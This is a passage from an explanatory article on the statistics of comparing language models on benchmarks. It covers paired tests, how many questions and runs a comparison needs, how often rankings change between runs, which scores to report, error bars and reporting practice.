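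Some differences between two models' answers are due to chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed items. The model correctly rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven items, with four rejected only the first time and three only the second. McNemar's test allows for such chance differences, but they make a real difference between models harder to detect.

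### Using several runs

McNemar's test needs one mark per question from each model, so it doesn't apply directly to ten runs. Pooling all the answers is the worst solution, because it again treats repeated answers to a question as independent. If all ten runs of the invented test gave the results in the table, the pooled count would be 60 to 20, and the formula would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

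Taking each model's majority answer reduces the repeated answers to one mark per question, but the test then compares the models under majority voting. A tester who wants to compare single answers should average each model's marks on each question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and analyse the 40 differences. The paired standard error is calculated from these differences, and Miller gives a version for questions that come in related groups.

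A sign test on these 40 differences can lose much of the information from the extra runs, because it counts a difference of 0.1 as much as a difference of 1. Suppose six of the coin-flip questions have slightly different averages by chance, three in each direction. The sign test then counts seven questions for B and three for A, which gives a p-value of 0.34. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and gives the large ones more weight, and its p-value on the same results is roughly 0.1. *IRTIQA* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon test for scores that can take many values and McNemar's test for right-or-wrong marks.

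Testers who compare many models also need to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would have p-values below 0.05 on average. *IRTIQA* and the study that retested Opus 5 use Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

### How many questions a comparison needs

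A tester can estimate the necessary number of questions in advance. Let δ be the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² the variance of the difference in p across questions, and σ² each model's answer variance. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, Miller's formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

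With the variances from the invented test (0.09, 0.05 and 0.05), detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 314 questions with ten runs per model and about 596 with one run. This assumes that the models differ on roughly 9% of questions and that most but not all of these favour the better model. The single-run test needs nearly twice as many questions but only about 1,200 answers in total, compared with about 6,300 with ten runs. As with a single score, the better choice depends on how much questions and answers cost.

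The formula also gives the smallest true difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. The table shows this difference in percentage points, assuming the same variances.

| Questions | One run per model | Ten runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

With 40 questions and ten runs, B's true advantage of 10 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. The figures for 40 questions are also slightly too favorable because they rely on a normal approximation.

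The variances differ between tests, and a tester has to estimate them from earlier results. Miller's own examples assume larger variances. With 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. In another example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions even when the answers have no randomness, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

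Yes/no tests need more questions than open-ended ones to detect the same difference in ability, because lucky guesses roughly halve the gap between two models' scores. The formula squares this gap, δ, so halving it quadruples the number of questions needed if the variances stay the same.

### How often rankings change

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores on short tests vary from run to run. They tested nine small open-weight models, each with 20 random seeds, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, one of 30 and one of 40. They report spreads of 5 to 15 points between seeds and call these standard deviations, but the upper end is too high for that. Even if every answer were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation on 30 questions would be only about 9 points. In their later results,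 over ten seeds, the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 9 points on tests of this length.

Variation between runs can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the 30 problems from 2024, the original model scored 28.7% and Open-RS1 scored 28.9%. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and kept a clear advantage across several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this short.

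But ten runs don't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. A third model, FastCuRL, beat the original by 7.6 points on the 2024 problems but by only 4.7 on the 2025 problems, where the gain was no longer significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign that its developers had tuned it to the older test. They may be right, but with only 30 problems a year, the gain could also have shrunk this much by chance.

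Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation is All You Need* that, with certain seeds, a smaller model could match or beat a larger one from the same family. In their experiments, an average over 32 runs generally came within about one point of the average over 64.

*ReasonBENCH* measures how often a single run of each of two models puts them in the wrong order. It ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks. On 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini beat its nearest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of head-to-head runs. A tester who ran each model once would have had about a one in eight chance of not seeing o4-mini ahead. If the runs are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, o4-mini would come out ahead in more than 99% of comparisons between five-run averages.

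That would establish which model scores higher on those 100 questions, but not on others like them. In the invented test, B beats A in 96% of single head-to-head runs and loses in 1%. But its whole advantage comes from four questions, so its lead might not hold on similar questions.

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) took stored results from hundreds of models on four large tests, selected small subsets of the questions, and checked whether each subset put two models in the same order as the full test. They called a subset reliable for a given gap between the models if the two orders matched at least 80% of the time.

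With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, no method of selecting questions could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart. The best method picked questions using the results of earlier models, which someone writing a new test doesn't have. Random selection did far worse. Ten random questions from the older MMLU test could reliably rank only models about 20 points apart. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, 51% of the comparisons among 32 models of similar size were too close to rank reliably. Ranking models with similar scores often took about 250 questions, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the other methods.

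The 80% standard is also easier to meet than the one in Miller's formula. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, while detecting that difference as significant with the same probability requires 2.8. Yauney and colleagues found that 250 questions were enough to reliably rank models about 2 points apart, and the variances from the invented test give a similar figure of 2.3 points for one run. To detect a significant difference equally often, the gap would have to be nearly 8 points, or the test would need many more questions.

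Most of these tests don't use yes/no questions, although BIG-Bench Hard, one of the four that Yauney and colleagues studied, includes the navigation task described earlier. Short yes/no tests have the same limits, since changing one answer moves a 40-question score by 2.5 points in any format. But the exact spreads from these tests don't apply to yes/no questions, where the spread depends on how often a model guesses at random and how strongly it favours one answer.

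## What to report

A tester who asks every question ten times can summarize the hundreds of answers in several ways, which measure different things. A reader who sees only "80%" can't tell which one the tester used.

### Several scores from the same answers

Model A from the invented 40-question test always gets 24 questions right, always gets 8 wrong and answers the other 8 by coin flip. Over ten runs, its mean accuracy is about 70%. It gets 60% of the questions right in all ten runs and 80% right in at least one, because ten coin flips almost always produce at least one right answer. If the tester publishes only the best of the ten runs, the published score averages about 75%.

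The table compares model A with two invented guessers on a test with 20 yes-questions and 20 no-questions. All figures are expected scores in percent.

| Invented model | Mean accuracy | Right at least once in ten | Right all ten times | Best of ten runs | Majority of eleven answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 80 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 50 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 62 | 50 |
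| Always says yes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For a question with per-question probability p and K independent tries, the chances of being right at least once and every time are

$$1-(1-p)^K \quad\text{and}\quad p^K$$

Both scores depend on the number of tries, K, so neither means much unless the tester also reports K. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try (p = 0.95), its chance of being right every time is 60% over ten tries but only 0.6% over a hundred.

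"Right at least once", often called pass@k, makes sense for programming problems, where software can test each attempt and keep one that works. It makes no sense for yes/no questions, because ten answers that include both "yes" and "no" don't help a user who doesn't already know which is correct, and a coin tosser gets a nearly perfect score. "Right all ten times" suits users who can't tolerate an occasional error, but it favours repeating one guess over guessing afresh each time, as the last two rows show. The best run's score has no comparable use, since a tester can raise it just by running the test more times.

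In majority voting, the more common of several answers counts as the model's answer, and an odd number of tries avoids ties. Voting moves the chance of a right answer away from one half. With eleven tries, a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right on each try is answered correctly 75% of the time, and one with a 40% chance only 25% of the time. If the chance is exactly one half, voting doesn't change it, so model A still scores 70%. Its voted score varies by 3.5 points from one set of eleven runs to the next, as much as the score of a single run, while the mean of eleven runs varies by only 1.1. Testers should report the voted score if users will also vote, and the mean if users will ask only once.

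### Right in 51, 90 or 100 of 100 tries

*Prompting Science Report 1*, a short study from the Wharton School, shows how much the choice of what to report can matter. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They asked every question 100 times under each of four prompts at temperature 0. They then used three separate thresholds for passing a question, which were correct answers in all 100 tries, in at least 90, and in at least 51.

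The table shows how far the share of passed questions was above or below 25%, which the researchers used as the score for random guessing. The standard prompt told the model how to format its answer, and the other prompt left that instruction out.

| Model and prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 right | At least 51 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | +5.1 | +11.1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-4o, no format instruction | −3.5 | +5.1 | +20.7 |
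| GPT-4o mini, standard | +4.5 | +7.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, no format instruction | −8.1 | −2.0 | +17.2 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored significantly above 25% at the two lower thresholds but not at the highest. Whether the format instruction seems to matter also depends on the threshold. Leaving it out lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o mini always got right by 12 points, but had no significant effect on the share it got right in at least 51 tries. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without changing which answer they usually gave.

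The 25% baseline describes a guesser that picks one option per question and repeats it, which would pass 25% of the questions at every threshold. A guesser that picks an option at random on every try would almost never be right 51 times out of 100. GPT-4o was right all 100 times on only slightly more questions than the repeating guesser would be, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o was guessing. On yes/no questions, the repeating guesser would pass 50% at every threshold, while the random guesser would pass about 46% at the lowest threshold and practically none at the other two.

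Meincke and colleagues also compared prompts that began with "Please" to prompts that began with "I order you". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order you" on another. These are the most extreme of 198 comparisons, but with 100 tries per prompt, chance can't explain gaps that large. The differences mostly cancelled out across all the questions, so large effects of wording on individual questions may not show up in a total. This is one reason to publish the exact prompt.

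### Error bars in published results

Many published scores come with no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 16% of the papers gave an uncertainty estimate or ran a statistical test. Arawjo's undated blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, describes the 16% as papers that ran a statistical test, but the share that did so may be lower. Practice may have improved since 2024, though *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR conference, still describes the use of such methods as uneven.

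Bean and colleagues also found that only 17% of the papers used any questions chosen at random. The usual confidence interval for accuracy on similar questions assumes that the questions were chosen at random, so for most of these tests it would be an approximation at best.

When developers publish error bars, readers often can't tell what they show. Arawjo found that Scale AI gave a number after a ± sign without a label, and called it only a "range" on its full leaderboard. Anthropic labelled some bars as computed by "bootstrap sampling within problems", but didn't say whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. If that label is literally correct, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. For the average of ten runs on the invented test, leaving it out would reduce the standard error from 6.4 points to 1.1.

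Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, because readers tend to treat any error bar as almost certain to contain the true value, while a bar of one standard error in each direction does so only about 68% of the time. Assuming equal standard errors and independent scores, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when two one-standard-error bars just touch, and about 0.006 when two 95% intervals just touch. Neither kind of bar works well for comparing two models that answered the same questions, since the paired difference has its own interval.

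Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, labels its standard errors on some of its pages. One such page compares its GPQA Diamond scores with those that eight developers reported or endorsed for their own models. Epoch's standard errors range from 2.0 to 3.2 points. GPT-5, for example, scored 84.5% in Epoch's test, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and 85.7% in OpenAI's. None of the eight differences was significant, and Epoch found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores.

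This check is more lenient than it looks. The standard errors are about as large as you would expect from 198 questions if the choice of questions counts as a source of error. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so a different choice would have changed both scores in much the same way. With the published standard error, OpenAI could have overstated GPT-5's score by four points without the difference being significant. However, the largest difference was only 2.8 points, so large exaggerations seem unlikely for these models.

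Some developers now state how many runs they averaged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports averages over five runs unless it notes otherwise. Its main results table has no error bars, but the text gives standard errors for two sets of terminal-based tasks. On the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, with 10 to 12 tries per task, the standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic attributes most of this uncertainty to the tasks rather than to differences between runs, because on two thirds of the tasks a given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

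On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 10 or 15 tries per task, the standard errors were only 1.6 to 2 points. Those figures match the formula for 660 or 990 independent tries. Applied to repeated tries at 66 tasks, that formula is correct only if a model finds every task about equally hard, which is unlikely. Some of the contrast between the two benchmarks may therefore come from how Anthropic calculated the errors. (Anthropic has since released newer versions, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

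### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a tester is limited to 400 answers per model, on questions with the same mix of steady and unsteady answers as the invented test. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for different ways of using those answers. The last column compares models A and B on the same questions.

| Questions × runs | Model A, these exact questions | Model A, similar questions | Paired difference, similar questions |
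|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 200 × 2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 × 4 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 40 × 10 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

No split beats 400 × 1, but with only one answer per question, the tester can't calculate the first column.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise of asking every question once and repeating a random subset. In their main example, a full evaluation would run 880 programming tasks five times each, but they can collect only 1,100 of the 4,400 answers. They use 880 to cover every task once and 220 for second tries. They then use the number of second tries that disagree with the first to bound how far the missing answers could change the score.

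On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, this design gave narrower 95% intervals than a random sample of all the planned answers in 15 of 16 cases. The median reduction was 31%. Some of the gain probably comes from covering every task, since a random quarter of the 4,400 answers would miss about 24% of the tasks.

The method is much less useful on short tests because its guarantee must hold for every possible pattern of missing answers. If all 220 second tries agree with the first tries, one of the paper's formulas gives an interval of about ±1 point. For 40 questions with ten planned runs each, and ten second tries that all agree, the same formula gives about ±23 points. The intervals also apply only to the planned answers to these exact tasks.

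Another option is to give more tries to the questions whose answers vary. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests asking every question a few times and then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to the spread of each question's scores:

$$m_i = \frac{\sigma_i B}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the scores on question i, B is the number of answers to divide among the questions, and $m_i$ is the number that question i gets. On the invented test, all the extra tries should go to the eight coin-flip questions. But a coin-flip question has a one in eight chance of giving the same answer in all four of its first tries. It would then look steady, get no further tries and count as fully right or fully wrong. With 400 answers in total and only four first tries per question, this would more than cancel the gain. Even with more first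 tries, the method only makes the score more precise for the particular questions on the test.

For a test meant to represent similar questions, a reasonable rule is to ask every suitable question once before repeating any, and to keep a fifth of the answers for second tries on a random quarter of the questions. With 400 answers, that means 320 questions and 80 second tries. Model A's standard error would be 2.5 points, compared with 2.3 for 400 questions asked once each, but the tester could also estimate how much the model's answers to the same question vary.

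If adding a question takes more resources than generating three or four answers, repeated sampling becomes worthwhile, and the formula for K given earlier gives the number of answers to sample per question. The exact number matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that using five runs when about 16 would be best widens the interval by 1.3%, and using five when one or two would be best widens it by 9%.

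A tester who has only 40 questions and can't get more should spend the rest of the budget on more runs until they stop helping. Once the answer variance divided by K is less than a tenth of the question variance, even unlimited further runs would narrow the interval by less than 5%. That happens at four runs for model A's own score and at about twelve for the paired difference between A and B. A tester who wants to study the run-to-run spread needs more runs. *ReasonBENCH* used 30 for this purpose, more than three times its calculated minimum.

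### A model results table

The table below is an example of how to report a comparison of models A and B. All the results are invented. Accuracies are in percent, and spreads and differences are in percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions × runs | 40 × 10 | 40 × 10 | |
| Mean accuracy | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Accuracy on the 20 yes-questions | 80 | 80 | 0 |
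| Accuracy on the 20 no-questions | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Unusable replies, counted as wrong | 4 of 400 | 2 of 400 | |
| Questions with both right and wrong answers | 8 | 8 | |
| Run-to-run spread | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 95% interval, these 40 questions | 68 to 72 | 78 to 82 | +7 to +13 |
| 95% interval, similar questions | 57 to 83 | 69 to 91 | +0.2 to +19.8 |

The accompanying paragraph gives the settings and explains the main result:

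> On 1 December 2026, we asked both models 40 yes/no questions ten times each, always in a new conversation without stored memory, tools or other instructions. Each prompt was the question followed by "Answer with yes or no only." Both models reasoned at their default setting before replying, and neither service let us set the temperature. We scored the first word of each reply and counted the reply as wrong if that word was neither yes nor no. The services returned the same model version names throughout. B scored 10 points higher than A, and we calculated the interval for this difference question by question. B is clearly better on these 40 questions, but its lead comes from only four of them, so the evidence that it is better on similar questions is weak. One of us wrote all the questions, so "similar" means questions that this person might have written. We have published every reply with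 its mark.

A and B are equally accurate on questions whose correct answer is yes, so B's whole lead comes from questions whose correct answer is no. Total accuracy doesn't show this difference. A may therefore reason as well as B but lean towards "yes". The tester could check this by changing the facts in those four questions so that the correct answer becomes yes.

Each model's two intervals need separate labels because one is for its accuracy on these questions and the other is for its accuracy in general. A reader who saw only "70 ± 2" and "80 ± 2" would think the test had settled which model is better in general. A reader who saw only the wide intervals, which overlap, might think the test had shown nothing, even though B would almost certainly score higher again on the same questions. The labels matter even with hundreds of questions, because the two kinds of interval can still lead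 to different conclusions.

Publishing the models' answers to each question lets other people apply a different scoring rule, look for answer bias or make a paired comparison with a third model. Chandrahas's evalci software uses a table for this, with one row per answer and columns for the question, the model, the score and the attempt number. The full text of each reply is also worth keeping, since nobody can regrade a reply from its score alone. If testers worry that later models will train on the questions, they can publish the scores with question numbers and withhold the text. Zhou and colleagues released the scores and problem numbers for their programming test but not the programs the models wrote.

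Without per-question results, even a very large test can fail to separate models with close scores. Chandrahas reanalysed a published comparison of nine older models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Only the total scores were public, so a paired test was impossible. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. A paired test might have shown that some of these gaps were real.
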